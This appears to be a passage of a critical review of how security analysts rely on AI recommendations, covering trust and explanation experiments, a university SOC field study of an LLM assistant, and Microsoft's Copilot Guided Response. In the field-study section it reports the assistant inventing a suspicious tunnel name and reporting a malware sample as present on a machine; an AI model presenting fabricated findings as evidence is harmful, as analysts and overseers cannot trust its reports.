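Chowdhury and Tanvir conclude from a simulation that misaligned confidence displays substantially increase missed attacks. They assumed that analysts who see raw confidence wait until it reaches 70% before acting, and that analysts who see the cost-based recommendation always follow it. The simulation shows the cost of following those rules, but an experiment would have to test whether real displays lead people to follow them. With the random forest, the misaligned display even had a slightly lower cost than the label alone.

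The third display also has a safety rule to escalate uncertain alerts just below the threshold. This rule can never take effect, because the paper counts an alert as highly uncertain only when its corrected probability is between 45% and 55%, well above the 9% threshold. The savings must therefore come from the lower threshold and the corrected probabilities.

Simulated analysts also don't get tired. With the linear model, moving from the label to the cost-based rule adds 28,844 cases to the investigation queue, of which 7,437 are false alarms and 21,407 are real attacks. People with that many extra cases might start closing some unread. Chowdhury and Tanvir describe a study with 25 graduate students and 15 practitioners that could examine this, but leave it for future work.

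### Delayed outcomes and misplaced blame

People can learn how far to rely on advice if they soon find out whether it was right. Srinivasan and Thomason's participants found out after every problem. In *Biased Error Attribution in Multi-Agent Human-AI Systems Under Delayed Feedback*, Parakh and Feigh (2026) studied a game in which the result depends on a series of decisions. The player commands a naval force with five aircraft and divides them between defending one carrier and attacking another. Once a minute, for up to seven minutes, one AI adviser recommends how many aircraft should defend and another recommends how many should attack. Both advisers are learned policies. The player has 30 seconds to enter an allocation. The advice is lenient because the player can choose any allocation, but it consists of two separate recommendations rather than a slate. The analysis covers 26 video-game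 players, who each played six scored games.

Players did best when they launched their defenders late and gradually. The defence adviser tended to recommend launching them immediately and in batches, so players needed to override it. The timing of attacks mattered less. After a bad game, however, players often kept the same defensive approach and delayed their attacks, although the attack adviser usually recommended starting early. This shift was much less common after good games (p = 0.002). Players also became more defensive after large losses than after large gains, a moderate effect (p = 0.043), but there was no reliable difference between smaller losses and gains.

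Parakh and Feigh interpret this as misplaced blame. The players seemed to correct the less important decision, but the experiment can't show whom they blamed, because the researchers inferred blame from moves and didn't analyse the players' questionnaire answers. It also can't show that the delay was responsible, since no group received immediate feedback. Players could also see a running score throughout. The best strategy was simply the one that scored highest in these games, and the difficulty changed from one game to the next, which may itself have led players to change tactics.

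The easy games had poorly trained advisers, and the medium and hard games had fully trained ones, so a player who judged the advisers by the score would have tended to prefer the worse ones. The paper doesn't report whether players did.

A security operator can face the same problem. Suppose a system recommends isolating 100 laptops, each with the same 30% chance of attack and the same losses as in the original finance laptop example. Isolating all of them loses 580 hours of work, while watching all of them loses 3,000. But 70 of the isolations interrupt someone whose laptop was not under attack, and many of those people will complain. Isolation may stop the 30 real attacks so early that nothing visible happens. The operator notices that most isolations were unnecessary, and may wrongly conclude that she should stop isolating laptops.

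Bad advice can look good when its consequences are delayed. If the system recommends watching a laptop and the intruder waits three months before stealing anything, the recommendation will seem right for three months. By the time of the theft, the analyst may have reset passwords, changed firewall rules and accepted advice from a second system. The most recent of these decisions is the easiest to blame, even if the intruder got in before any of them.

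A slate system that learns from the analyst's choices can make the problem worse. If she begins rejecting isolation, the choice model's estimate of its appeal to her falls. Depending on the other options, the system may then leave isolation off the slate, and she will have fewer chances to discover her mistake.

Early experience with an AI tool may especially affect whether people follow its advice. In *Calibrating Trust in AI-Driven Cyber Defences*, Malamas and Koutras (2026) had people sort simulated alerts with an AI tool. They report that people who received misleading advice early kept overriding the tool after it improved, while others gradually came to accept its advice with little scrutiny. They also report that people followed assertive wording more readily than hedged wording. The paper charts what it calls a representative trend but doesn't give the number of participants, the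 size of the effects or any statistical tests. It also states that everyone saw the same alerts in the same order, which is hard to reconcile with a comparison between people who did and didn't encounter an early error. Perhaps only some of them noticed the error.

Parakh and Feigh cite a 2021 experiment by Nourani and colleagues in which people judging whether cooks were following kitchen rules relied more heavily on an AI if its first suggestions were right. If a recommender performs unusually well or badly in its first week in a SOC, that could affect how analysts use it long afterwards, but there is too little evidence from security work to estimate by how much.

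### Explanations

An explanation is supposed to help people tell good advice from bad by giving the reason for it. Srinivasan and Thomason tested short explanations in which the language model GPT-4o argued for every possible answer, including the wrong ones. Each condition had 30 members of the public or 20 doctors. When the system showed these explanations only to people whose trust was below 5 out of 10, rejection of correct advice in those cases fell by 13–31% and final accuracy rose by 10–19%.

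Showing the explanations every time did not produce similar gains, and it made the doctors less accurate. The researchers suspect that people who saw many misleading explanations stopped believing any of them. When trust was above 8, counter-explanations, which gave reasons the AI might be wrong, helped more. They reduced acceptance of wrong advice by 10–23% and raised accuracy by 8–20%.

The researchers then replaced the simulation with a real language model, Llama 3.1 8B, and adjusted its explanations to each person's level of trust. Two groups of 30 people answered the science questions.

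| | No explanations | Explanations adjusted to trust |
|---|---|---|
| Right advice rejected when trust was low | 65.1% | 44.4% |
| Wrong advice accepted when trust was high | 56.4% | 42.4% |
| Final accuracy when trust was low or high | 58.4% | 67.8% |

These are substantial improvements for such short texts. But in the test of supporting explanations, people had to wait 15 seconds before giving their final answer, and the extra time may also have helped. A group that waited 15 seconds without an explanation would have separated the two effects.

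People with security knowledge did not benefit in the same way. In *You Know Why, but Still Rely*, Roch, Sievers and colleagues (2026) asked 139 such people to block malicious internet domains, with or without explanations of an AI's decisions. The explanations lowered trust and did not improve performance. Participants' comments suggest that they had their own criteria and became doubtful when the AI used different ones. They probably did not doubt mainly the wrong recommendations, since that should have improved their performance.

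The two studies are compatible, since Roch and colleagues did not test explanations that appeared only when trust was unusually high or low. Checkable evidence, such as a screenshot of what the system found, might also work differently from an argument that sounds just as convincing when the answer is wrong. When the AI recommends a set of actions, a reason for the second option could act as a counter-explanation for the first, but neither study tested this.

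To adjust explanations to an analyst's trust, the system needs an estimate of that trust. Srinivasan and Thomason tried to estimate trust from people's past interactions, but none of their five methods reliably identified high or low trust. The alternative is to ask analysts to rate their trust after every ticket, but a tired analyst may soon give the same number each time. High trust may also be justified, in which case a counter-explanation could make an analyst doubt a reliable system and reject correct advice.

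Explanations also take time to read. A SOC team that receives 4,484 alerts a day would spend nearly 19 person-hours a day reading explanations if it spent 15 seconds on one for each alert. A slate with three explanations could take three times as long. Roch and colleagues found no increase in perceived workload, but perceived workload is different from time spent, and a single study task is much shorter than a shift.

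### Pauses and deciding first

Cognitive forcing means designing a task so that a person has to think before accepting advice. The simplest version is a pause. In another test with the science questions, Srinivasan and Thomason made people with high trust wait 10 seconds after seeing the AI's answer, which reduced their reliance on wrong advice. For people with low trust, it did not help to show a message for 10 seconds before the answer saying that the AI was thinking. It may matter that people could examine the advice only during the first kind of delay, but the two groups also began with different levels of trust, so the comparison doesn't show whether it does.

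A stronger version asks the operator to decide before seeing the advice, so that she has to look at the alert herself and can only change her mind deliberately. Pekaric, Zech and Mattson (2025), in *LLMs in Cybersecurity*, illustrate why this might be valuable. They ran two exploratory focus groups on security decisions, one unaided and one with a language model. The group with the model was more accurate and consistent on routine decisions, but the researchers warn that such help can weaken independent reasoning. Two focus groups are too few to measure either effect.

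The main evidence for cognitive forcing is a 2021 experiment by Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, which Srinivasan and Thomason cite as showing that it reduces overreliance. The experiments by Horowitz and Kahn and by Srinivasan and Thomason cannot test the effect of deciding before seeing advice, because everyone who received advice had already given an answer. They do show that deciding first isn't enough on its own. Without any other help, people with high trust in the language model still accepted 56.4% of its wrong answers after giving their own.

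Deciding first could also make people stick to a wrong answer. The doctors rejected 40% of correct diagnoses even when their trust was not low, perhaps partly because they were attached to their first answers. By the earlier calculation, though, doctors following a sensible rule would have rejected about as many.

When the AI recommends several actions, deciding before seeing them has a further advantage. An analyst who writes down "call the owner" before three options appear has a record of an action that isn't on the list, which the list might otherwise have made her forget. The record also helps show whether she relied on the AI or already agreed with it.

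Requiring an analyst to decide without the recommender makes her do the work it was meant to save. If an unaided decision takes ten minutes, requiring one for every alert would remove most of the system's benefit. Requiring one for a random 1 in 20 alerts would add at most 30 seconds per alert on average and give the SOC a regular sample of independent decisions. However, analysts might think carefully about those alerts and continue to accept the first option on all the others.

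## A field study of analysts using an AI assistant on real alerts

In *It is Not Yet Another Tool*, Banstola, Al Faisal and colleagues (2026) studied analysts who handled real alerts in a working SOC and were accountable for the results. Unlike in a laboratory study, nobody knew in advance which advice was wrong. The analysts saw one recommendation at a time, generated by a language model rather than a learned policy.

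### The SOC and its assistant

The study ran for about 14 months in the SOC of a large university. Two doctoral students trained there and worked regular shifts as tier 1 analysts alongside 10 to 20 student analysts, two full-time analysts and two managers. The doctoral students noticed that judging an alert took only a small part of the time spent on it. Analysts spent much of a shift copying values from one tool into the next and waiting. The doctoral students built an assistant, the SOC AI Companion, to take over this work.

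The assistant is a language model that can call a fixed set of tools. For a typical ticket, it looks up the outside address in threat-intelligence services, searches the logs for the internal address that contacted it, works out which device was using that internal address at the time, and finds the device's owner. It then drafts a report in the SOC's usual format, with a verdict, the evidence and a recommendation. The tools can only read data, so the assistant can't isolate a machine, disable an account or close a ticket. Analysts can question it, give it facts, run the investigation again or rewrite its system prompt (its standing instructions).

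Each draft carried one recommendation, such as blocking an address, isolating a machine, investigating further or doing nothing. This is level 4 on the ten-level scale of automation, except that accepting the suggestion only put a sentence in a report and changed nothing on the network. A recommendation could have more than one part. *Experiences of Using Agentic AI to Fill Tooling Gaps in a Security Operations Center* (Banstola, Al Faisal and Ou, 2026) includes the system prompt of an earlier version. Its instructions were to recommend blocking the outside address if the alert was malicious and to give no more than two recommendations. In the paper's worked example, the two were to contain the machine and block the address, which are steps to take together rather than alternatives. The prompt had no instruction to weigh an action's downsides, so in that version the recommendation followed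 almost automatically from the verdict.

### Comparing drafts with filed reports

The doctoral students first used the assistant on their own tickets. On 29 April 2026 they opened it to other analysts, choosing those the managers considered experienced. By 31 July, six analysts had used it on 108 tickets. Three of them handled 100 of those tickets.

For each ticket, the researchers compared the assistant's draft with the report that the analyst filed. They recorded what the analyst had kept, cut or added, and classed the verdict in each as benign, uncertain or malicious. They used 30 tickets to settle their coding rules, then coded the other 78 independently and agreed on 99% of their decisions. This agreement shows that they applied the labels consistently, but it doesn't measure whether the verdicts were right.

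The researchers also calculated "draft reuse", a score for how similar the analyst's report was to the draft. The median was 96.7%, but the scores fell into two groups because analysts tended either to keep the draft nearly unchanged or to write their own report. Reports that analysts wrote themselves still scored about 50% because they mentioned the same addresses and machines as the draft.

The score ignores word order and can stay high when the meaning changes. It is computed with the software library RapidFuzz, whose documentation says that two texts score 100 whenever all the words of one appear in the other. "This traffic is malicious" and "this traffic is not malicious" would therefore count as a perfect match. Median reuse was 94.2% when analysts deleted the recommendation and 97.2% when they kept it. Banstola and colleagues take this as a sign that analysts who rejected the action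 still accepted the investigation. They are probably right, because the hand coding found 20 tickets on which the analyst pasted essentially the whole draft and changed only the recommendation. But the reuse scores are weak evidence for this, since cutting a sentence or two would barely change them.

### Accepting the evidence and accepting the action

Analysts reused at least some of the assistant's content on 98 tickets (91%). They kept its verdict on 72 (67%) and its recommendation on 74 (69%).

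The 91% includes 63 drafts that analysts used only in part, seven of which the researchers describe as rewritten. Analysts used the text essentially word for word on 35 tickets. The 69% includes 38 drafts with a benign verdict, which therefore recommended no action and gave the analyst nothing to remove. Without those, analysts kept 36 of 70 recommendations, or 51%.

The table gives the breakdown by the assistant's verdict. Some of the closing verdicts follow from the published totals by subtraction.

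| Assistant's verdict | Drafts | Closed as benign | Closed as uncertain | Closed as malicious | Recommendation kept | Recommendation struck |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benign | 38 | 38 | 0 | 0 | 38 | 0 |
| Uncertain | 40 | 26 | 12 | 2 | 16 | 24 |
| Malicious | 30 | 7 | 1 | 22 | 20 | 10 |

Analysts lowered 34 verdicts and raised two. The researchers compared the assistant's drafts with the filed reports and found no case in which an analyst added an action or replaced one with something stronger. They may have missed one added action, because one analyst told the assistant to change its report to recommend blocking a domain. If the draft they compared already included that change, it would have matched the filed report.

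Analysts struck recommendations for different reasons depending on the verdict. In two of the ten malicious cases, the recommended action had already been taken, such as disabling the user's account or dropping the traffic. In the other eight, the analyst also lowered the verdict. Uncertain drafts left the decision to the analyst, who deleted the stated doubt on 26 tickets and closed the alert as benign. The analyst may have known better, although "uncertain" may sometimes have been more accurate.

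Analysts in this SOC seem to have routinely judged the assistant's evidence separately from the actions it recommended. A log entry showing that a laptop contacted an address means much the same to anyone who reads it, but whether to isolate the laptop depends on who is using it, what else might explain the connection and how disruptive an interruption would be. The analyst with the finance laptop could accept every fact in such a draft and still reject isolation because of payroll.

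The results suggest that the assistant's verdict matters a great deal when modeling analysts' choices. Analysts were 1.5 times as likely to file "no action" as to keep the recommendation when the draft's verdict was uncertain, but half as likely when it was malicious. A model that gave "no action" the same appeal in both situations would predict both poorly. Analysts chose between one recommendation and no action, so the results don't show how they would have divided their choices among three recommendations.

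### The tunnel alerts

Of the 26 uncertain drafts that analysts closed as benign, 15 came from a single detection rule for Cloudflare tunnels. Cloudflare, an internet infrastructure company, offers these tunnels to let people outside a network reach a machine inside it. By default, each tunnel is named with four common words joined by hyphens. Detection software can spot this pattern even in encrypted traffic, because the connection's opening message contains the name in readable form. Tunnels have ordinary uses, but intruders, including a group named in the paper's sample ticket, also use them to control malware.

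The assistant could find the device and its owner, but none of its tools showed how common such tunnels were at the university. The analysts knew that students run their own devices and sometimes set up tunnels. Banstola and colleagues therefore attribute the assistant's hedging to a missing prior (a starting estimate of how likely an attack is) rather than a failure of reasoning.

Suppose an intruder is behind 1 in 100 tunnels at a university but 1 in 3 at a bank, where staff have little reason to open one. Even if the alert and every lookup were identical, with the original losses for the finance laptop, the best of the three options would be to keep watching at the university and to isolate the machine at the bank.

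The analysts' estimate may be right, but the study didn't check it. The SOC's task in the sample ticket was to confirm that the traffic was legitimate, and analysts can't confirm that for a particular tunnel from a belief about what students usually do. If they close these alerts on the base rate alone, they won't be able to tell an intruder's tunnel from the others, and the SOC will collect no evidence that could correct the estimate.

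People tend to state local knowledge too broadly, which makes it risky to write into the system prompt as a remedy. One analyst told the assistant that everything ending in the university's domain "is not malicious". This is a reasonable hint about one ticket, but as a standing instruction it would cause the assistant to overlook an intruder who had taken over a university machine.

The researchers recorded one fabrication, also on a tunnel alert. The assistant listed a tunnel name as suspicious, although the name appeared neither in the alert nor in any lookup. Nothing in the draft distinguished it from a real finding, and the analyst caught it only by asking where the name came from. Banstola and colleagues cite this as evidence of vigilance, but it is evidence only that one analyst was vigilant on one ticket. On 91 of the 108 tickets, analysts sent the assistant no follow-up message.

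### Seven outright conflicts

On seven tickets, the assistant called an alert malicious and the analyst closed it as benign. The researchers consider only one of these a clear error by the assistant. In that case, a Windows machine had contacted a harmless public service that tells visitors their IP address. The detection rule flags such contact because some password-stealing malware uses these services to report where a victim is. As background, the ticket linked to a page on VirusTotal, which collects results from many malware scanners, about one sample of that malware. The assistant looked up the sample and reported it as though it were on the machine, even though it wrote in the same draft that no matching activity had turned up there.

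The other six were judgement calls. Five depended on how much weight to give an address's clean reputation when the traffic matched a rule for malicious activity. In four of those, the traffic came from large cloud providers' addresses and the firewall had already dropped it. The assistant still called it malicious, but the analysts called it benign because nothing had got through.

Both verdicts could be right, because a failed attack is meant to do harm but does none. "Benign" is more useful for deciding whether anyone needs to act, while "malicious" is more useful for knowing whether someone is attacking the university. A measure of agreement between verdicts counts this as a conflict even if the analyst and the assistant agree completely about what happened.

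In an earlier test, which Banstola and colleagues ran before other analysts had access, accepting a bad recommendation from the assistant might have taken a university web server offline. A rule had flagged a possible attack on the database behind the server, and the assistant recommended isolating the host and blocking the sender. When the person handling the ticket told it to examine the traffic itself, it found that the word "Reverse" in the file name of a requested image had triggered the rule. It then changed its verdict to a likely false alarm.

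### Screenshots and ease of checking

At first, the assistant reported its lookup results as text. Analysts were unwilling to accept the results even when they were correct, and one insisted on repeating the lookups by hand. The researchers then added a browser that opened the page behind each lookup and saved a screenshot. The language model could produce only text, so it couldn't have made up the screenshots.

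| | Before screenshots | After screenshots |
|---|---|---|
| Tickets | 3 | 105 |
| Median draft reuse | 50.0% | 96.7% |
| Mean draft reuse | 66.0% | 86.1% |
| Drafts with at least 95% reuse | 1 | 58 |

Banstola and colleagues conclude that ease of checking matters most for adoption. Three tickets are far too few to support a before-and-after comparison of reuse, and the researchers present the comparison only as a description. The growth in use is somewhat better evidence. Analysts barely used the assistant in its first four weeks, but in the last four weeks of the usage record they used it on 47.9% of the SOC's tickets. Other changes over the same period could also have contributed to this growth: analysts were gaining experience, some were writing their own prompts, and the researchers improved the standard prompt in July.

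Analysts may also have welcomed the new version because its screenshots saved them paperwork. Analysts in this SOC always attached screenshots to their reports, and reviewers expected them. When a draft had none, the analyst had to repeat the lookups to collect them. An experiment could separate the two explanations by letting analysts see the screenshots but requiring them to make their own for the report.

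Checking probably does matter, though. *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues, 2022) reports five experiments in which 731 people used a simulated AI to help solve mazes with known answers. Explanations reduced overreliance when the maze was hard to solve but the explanation was easy to check. Explanations made no difference on easy mazes, presumably because checking them took little less effort than solving the maze. People also relied less on wrong answers when they were paid more for correct ones.

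A screenshot of a reputation page fits this account, since reading it takes seconds and repeating the lookup takes longer. A recommendation to isolate a machine is harder to check, because no web page shows whether isolating a particular student's laptop is worthwhile. *In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) argues that explanations improve decisions only to the extent that they let a person verify the answer, and that most tasks don't allow easy verification whatever the explanation. The difficulty of checking recommendations may partly explain why analysts accepted them so much less often than the assistant's content, although analysts may also have disagreed with them.

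People can accept an answer without checking it, even when checking is easy. In *To Believe or Not To Believe* (Irons, Cooper and colleagues, 2026), 162 members of the public judged 15 answers that an AI had supposedly extracted from articles about wildlife. The researchers had made about 30% of the answers wrong. Participants saw the full article, three passages retrieved from it, or an explanation written by a language model. The last two rows below are not in the paper but follow from its averages.

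| | Full article | Retrieved passages | AI explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time per correct judgement | 45.8 s | 33.0 s | 25.4 s |
| Answers accepted | 71.5% | 64.7% | 86.5% |
| Judgements that were correct | 85.7% | 83.1% | 80.8% |
| Right answers accepted (implied) | 91% | 84% | 98% |
| Wrong answers accepted (implied) | 26% | 19% | 60% |

Retrieved passages are the closest equivalent to screenshots, because both come from the source. The passages made people faster without making them more credulous, which supports the change that the SOC researchers made. The AI explanations had the highest acceptance rate, so they would have looked like the best design in a study that measured only adoption, but they also led people to accept three times as many wrong answers as the passages did.

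Oddly, the public readily accepted AI-written text, but the SOC analysts resisted it. One likely reason is that the analysts had to sign the report and answer to a reviewer, while the public participants had little at stake.

Other experiments suggest that people often leave evidence unread. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) gave 308 people hard factual questions, each with one AI answer. Half of the AI answers were wrong. When the AI was wrong, people were right 31.8% of the time if its answer included links to sources and 21.8% of the time if it didn't. Yet 189 of the 308 never clicked a link. In *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers*, Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025) let 303 people ask a chatbot their own questions and rate the answers. They did not score whether the answers were right. Citations raised trust even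 when they led to random pages, and participants checked them for fewer than 10% of the answers that included them.

In the SOC, analysts kept all the assistant's screenshots on 78 tickets. Pasting a screenshot doesn't prove that anyone looked at it, though it is at least visible without a click. Analysts also added their own images to 51 tickets, so they had looked at some of the evidence themselves on nearly half the corpus.

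A genuine screenshot also doesn't show that the lookup was relevant. In the case of the harmless address service, an authentic screenshot of the VirusTotal page would have shown real malware but nothing about that machine.

### Prompts the analysts wrote themselves

Analysts sent the assistant a follow-up message on only 17 tickets, although the researchers had expected them to correct it in conversation. They preferred to change the system prompt, where they could set their own order of investigation and report layout.

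| System prompt | Tickets | Median draft reuse | Mean draft reuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 38 | 69.8% | 76.1% |
| Revised by the researchers | 15 | 94.2% | 89.0% |
| Written by an analyst | 55 | 98.2% | 91.1% |

Banstola and colleagues argue that analysts came to trust the assistant more as they shaped it. That is possible, but draft reuse can't establish it. An analyst who tells the assistant how to lay out a report will have less to edit, even if the verdicts are no better. The researchers' own revision of the prompt changed only the layout, and reuse was almost as high with it as with the analysts' prompts. Keener users were probably also more likely to write prompts.

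Personal prompts could even make errors harder to notice. If an analyst always stops investigating once she finds an innocent explanation for the traffic, and tells the assistant to do the same, its draft will tend to agree with her, and she will work faster but without a second opinion.

### The time saved

Banstola and colleagues estimate that the assistant saved its three main users 30–50% of their time per ticket. They measured the time from loading a ticket into the assistant to closing it. The SOC had no equivalent record for manual work, so they compared these times with estimates the analysts had given in interviews beforehand.

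| Analyst | Tickets | Median time with the assistant | Analyst's estimate of manual time | Analyst's account of the saving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A2 | 42 | 9.9 minutes | 10–20 minutes | Half |
| A3 | 39 | 7.6 minutes | About 15 minutes; up to an hour if novel | About 40% |
| A5 | 19 | 20.6 minutes | 8 minutes if routine; 20–30 if complex | 10 minutes per ticket |

The figures for A2 and A3 are consistent with a real saving, but those for A5 are hard to interpret. Adding the claimed 10-minute saving to A5's median gives about 31 minutes of manual work, slightly more than A5's own estimate for a complex ticket. The measured times include interruptions, which makes the assistant look slower than it was. But analysts chose which tickets to give it, and may have chosen the quicker ones.

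The earlier test by Banstola and colleagues timed each ticket both by hand and with the assistant, but it covered only eight tickets, and the assistant's builders did the work. They reported an average time saving of about 40%. The saving depended heavily on which method came first. On the four tickets they handled manually first, the assistant appears to have cut the total time by 56%. On the four they handled with the assistant first, it cut the time by only 4%, because the person already knew the ticket when the manual attempt began.

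Comparing only first attempts is fairer. These averaged just under 16 minutes by hand and 10 minutes with the assistant, a 37% reduction. That falls within the later estimate, although the four tickets handled by hand were different from the four handled with the assistant.

### Nobody checked who was right

Sorting these decisions into the two-by-two table of right and wrong advice would require knowing the right answer for each ticket. The researchers didn't have independent analysts investigate the tickets again, and the analysts who filed the reports had already read the assistant's drafts. The study therefore measures acceptance, and its 51% figure is consistent with a lot of overreliance, a lot of underreliance or very little of either.

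Banstola and colleagues say their observations seem to ease the concern that analysts overtrust AI. The analysts didn't approve everything, since they struck nearly half of the recommendations that called for action. But almost every change they made to a verdict or a recommendation was towards doing less. A careful analyst strikes the action and closes the alert as benign when it is a false alarm, but a tired analyst might do the same because it is the quickest way to finish a ticket.

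The conditions also favoured caution. The managers picked experienced analysts to reduce the chance of missed errors, so the newest tier 1 staff, who might rely on the assistant most, did not take part. The assistant had no official approval, and analysts used it at their own risk. Banstola and colleagues say that trust might change if management approved it. Even without approval, there were signs of growing dependence, and towards the end A2 told the researchers, "I don't work tickets without the Companion."

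The 38 benign drafts most need checking. Analysts closed all of them as benign, so any intrusion the assistant missed would be among these tickets, and neither the draft nor the filed report would show it. This kind of false assurance did the most damage when Liu and Gao tested language models as code auditors. Banstola and colleagues suggest hiring independent analysts to redo some of the tickets. Even if they redid all 38 benign ones and found no intrusion, the sample would be too small to rule out the assistant being wrong in about 8% of the cases it calls benign.

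## Usage logs, company trials and interviews

The university analysts used an assistant that two of their colleagues had built to fit the SOC's routines. Evidence of wider use comes from a commercial SOC, a Microsoft product with thousands of customers, and interviews and forum posts from many organisations. It includes both records of what operators did and operators' own accounts, which may not match.

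### What 45 analysts asked GPT-4

*LLMs in the SOC* (Singh, Tariq and colleagues, 2025) analysed 3,090 queries that 45 analysts sent to the language model GPT-4 between May 2023 and March 2024. The analysts worked for eSentire, a company that monitors its customers' networks around the clock. All had volunteered to try the model, and just over half were tier 1. They used it in a browser window with no connection to the SOC's systems or the internet, and company rules barred them from pasting in confidential data.

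Analysts mostly wanted explanations. In 31% of queries they asked about commands, typically by pasting one in and asking what it did. In another 22% they asked the model to write or improve text, such as an incident description, and 11% of queries concerned code and scripts. Conversations were short, and three-quarters of those with more than one query ended after two or three.

About 4% of queries, or roughly 120, asked for what Singh and colleagues call a recommendation, meaning a verdict such as whether something is malicious. The figure therefore doesn't measure how often analysts asked which action to take. Of the 950 queries about commands, 3% asked for a verdict, all from seven analysts.

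Singh and colleagues infer that most analysts preferred to see evidence and make the decision themselves. They recommend that SOC tools show evidence first and leave out prescriptive labels. The low figure is consistent with that preference, but the setup could also explain it. GPT-4 had no access to the alert, the logs or the name of the machine's owner, so there was little point in asking it for a decision.

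The model may also have given verdicts that nobody had asked for. Its answers about commands often included the command's likely purpose, signs of suspicious behaviour and suggested next steps. An analyst could ask what a command does, read that it looks like an attempt to log in without a password, and escalate the alert for that reason. The researchers coded the questions but not the answers, and they had no data on whether the resulting decisions were right. The analysts kept the formal authority to decide, but how much the model influenced their decisions is unknown.

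The requests people type into a chat box are also a poor guide to what they accept when software offers it unprompted. The university analysts received a recommendation with every draft and kept about half of those that called for action. The eSentire analysts rarely asked for a verdict, but they might have done the same if they had been offered a set of recommended actions.

Use of the model grew from fewer than 10 queries a day in the first months to more than 30 a day in early 2024. The number of analysts using it each month rose from 4 to a peak of 25. A few analysts accounted for most of the use. One sent about 600 queries, while 34 of the 45 analysts were light users. The two most common tasks stayed the same when the researchers left out the heaviest users.

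Thirteen of the light users stopped within two months. Nine had shown no sign of frustration, but three stopped after an apparent breakdown, such as two wrong answers in a row or a refusal. Two other analysts ran into apparent errors but kept using the model for months. The researchers didn't interview anyone, so they could only guess at the reasons.

Lochner and Keplinger (2025), in *Collaborative Intelligence*, used topic modelling, which groups texts by the words they share, to analyse ten months of language-model use at a large security provider. Lochner also co-wrote the study by Singh and colleagues, and both papers appear to use data from the same pilot, so they don't independently confirm each other.

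### Copilot Guided Response

Microsoft launched Copilot Guided Response in April 2024 as part of Defender XDR, which collects alerts from a customer's computers, email and cloud services. Guided Response is probably the closest thing in live security work to a learned policy that recommends responses to operators. For each incident (a group of related alerts), it can show a verdict, up to five similar past incidents and one or more containment actions.

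*AI-Driven Guided Response for Security Operation Centers with Microsoft Copilot for Security* (Freitas and Gharib, 2024) explains that the system learns by imitating analysts. Each week it gathers past alerts, with the verdicts and actions that customers' analysts recorded for them, and trains one random forest to predict the verdict and another to predict the action. The inputs include the detection rule, the severity and the organisation, so the models can learn the habits of a particular SOC. The models learn only which action analysts usually took, whereas a reinforcement learner in a simulated network is rewarded when an action limits the damage.

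The models process new alerts every 15 minutes. The possible verdicts are a real attack, a false positive and a "benign positive", which roughly means the rule detected something real but harmless. The possible actions are to contain a user's account, isolate a machine or stop a virtual machine. The analyst sees a recommendation only if the model's confidence passes a threshold, which Microsoft sets so that about 90% of the displayed recommendations should be right.

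The system ranks only the past incidents. Incidents that set off exactly the same detection rules come first, followed by those with a similar numerical description, with ties broken in favor of the more recent incident. The system recommends an action for each alert, then combines these recommendations for the whole incident. An analyst may therefore see several actions at once, but they are more likely to be steps for different accounts and machines than alternatives.

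| | Verdict | Containment action | Similar incidents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who supplied the right answer | Customers' analysts | Customers' analysts | Microsoft's security experts |
| Test result | 87% precision, 86% recall | 0.99 out of 1 on a score that combines precision and recall | 94% relevant |
| Coverage in use | 41% | 62% | 98% |

Precision is the share of incidents given a particular verdict for which it was correct, and recall is the share of incidents warranting that verdict that received it. The figures in the table are averages over several verdicts and regions.

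The near-perfect score for actions is less impressive than it looks because the action model was trained and tested only on alerts for which an analyst had taken one of the three actions. The test therefore measured only how well the model predicted which action the analyst took. Most alerts lead to no action, and deciding whether to act is usually harder than choosing an action. In the three largest regions, 86% of the recorded actions were account containment, so a program that always recommended it would have been right 86% of the time.

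The most dangerous error is to dismiss a real attack. In one region, the test covered 9,160 incidents, of which customers' analysts had graded 1,149 as real attacks. The model called 220 of these attacks benign or false positives. Freitas and Gharib describe such errors as rare, at 2.4%, but that is their share of all incidents. The model made them on 19% of the real attacks. The count seems to include every test incident in the region, even those where the model's confidence was too low for its verdict to be shown. Customers would therefore have seen fewer of these errors, though how many fewer depends on how confident the model was when it was wrong.

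Microsoft also reports that 89% of user responses were positive, based on whether people confirmed or dismissed a recommendation. This acceptance rate doesn't measure how often operators followed wrong recommendations, and it excludes people who neither confirmed nor dismissed a recommendation.

*GenAI-Driven Threat Detection with Microsoft Security Copilot* (2026) cites Copilot Guided Response as an industry-scale example of guided response and contrasts it with a newer agent that runs continuously in the background and looks for malicious activity by itself. The citation doesn't show whether Copilot Guided Response still uses the same models or offers the same three actions, so the figures above describe it only as of 2024.

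### Training and testing on operators' choices

Customers' analysts supplied both the examples used to train the verdict and action models and the answers Microsoft used to test them. A high score therefore means the models agree with analysts. If the analysts share a blind spot, the models will learn it and score higher for repeating it.

Suppose a SOC receives 1,000 alerts of one type, 10 of which come from real intruders. Working alone, the analysts recognise 6 of the 10 and close every other alert as benign. A model that learns to label every alert benign agrees with them 99.4% of the time. The SOC then starts showing the analysts the model's verdicts. Seeing a confident "benign" on each of the next 1,000 alerts, they recognise only 3 of 10 intruders. The model's accuracy, measured against the analysts' labels, rises to 99.7% because they now miss more attacks. Their feedback also looks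 excellent because they confirm nearly every recommendation, and the following week's training data contain even fewer alerts labelled as attacks.

This case is hypothetical, and Microsoft's figures don't show whether anything like it happened. But the system retrains every week on recent verdicts, and some analysts will have seen its recommendations before recording their own verdicts. It could happen with alerts like the ones about Cloudflare tunnels at the university, most of which analysts closed because of an untested belief about students.

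Errors in the analysts' verdicts also limit how well the test can measure accuracy. In the region with detailed results, the model agreed with the analysts on about 93% of incidents. If 10% of the analysts' verdicts were wrong, the model's true accuracy could be from 83% to 97%, depending on how many of those mistakes it repeated. Many of the verdicts may not be clearly right or wrong. In 81% of the model's errors, either the model or the analyst had chosen "benign positive", and Freitas and Gharib say that SOCs have no standard definition of that term.

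How Microsoft split the data probably raised the scores too. It used 70% of the incidents for training, 20% for testing and the rest for tuning, and balanced the sets by verdict or action but apparently not by date. Incidents from a single wave of attacks could therefore appear in both the training and test sets. Training on older incidents and testing on newer ones would be closer to what the product has to do.

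Imitation also conflates how likely an operator is to choose an action with how much good the action does, which the Slate-MDP treats separately. A model trained on past choices estimates the likelihood, so it is a plausible choice model, but displaying its top prediction as a recommendation assumes that the most likely choice is the best one. The model also can't recommend calling the laptop's owner, because calls aren't among the three actions it learns from.

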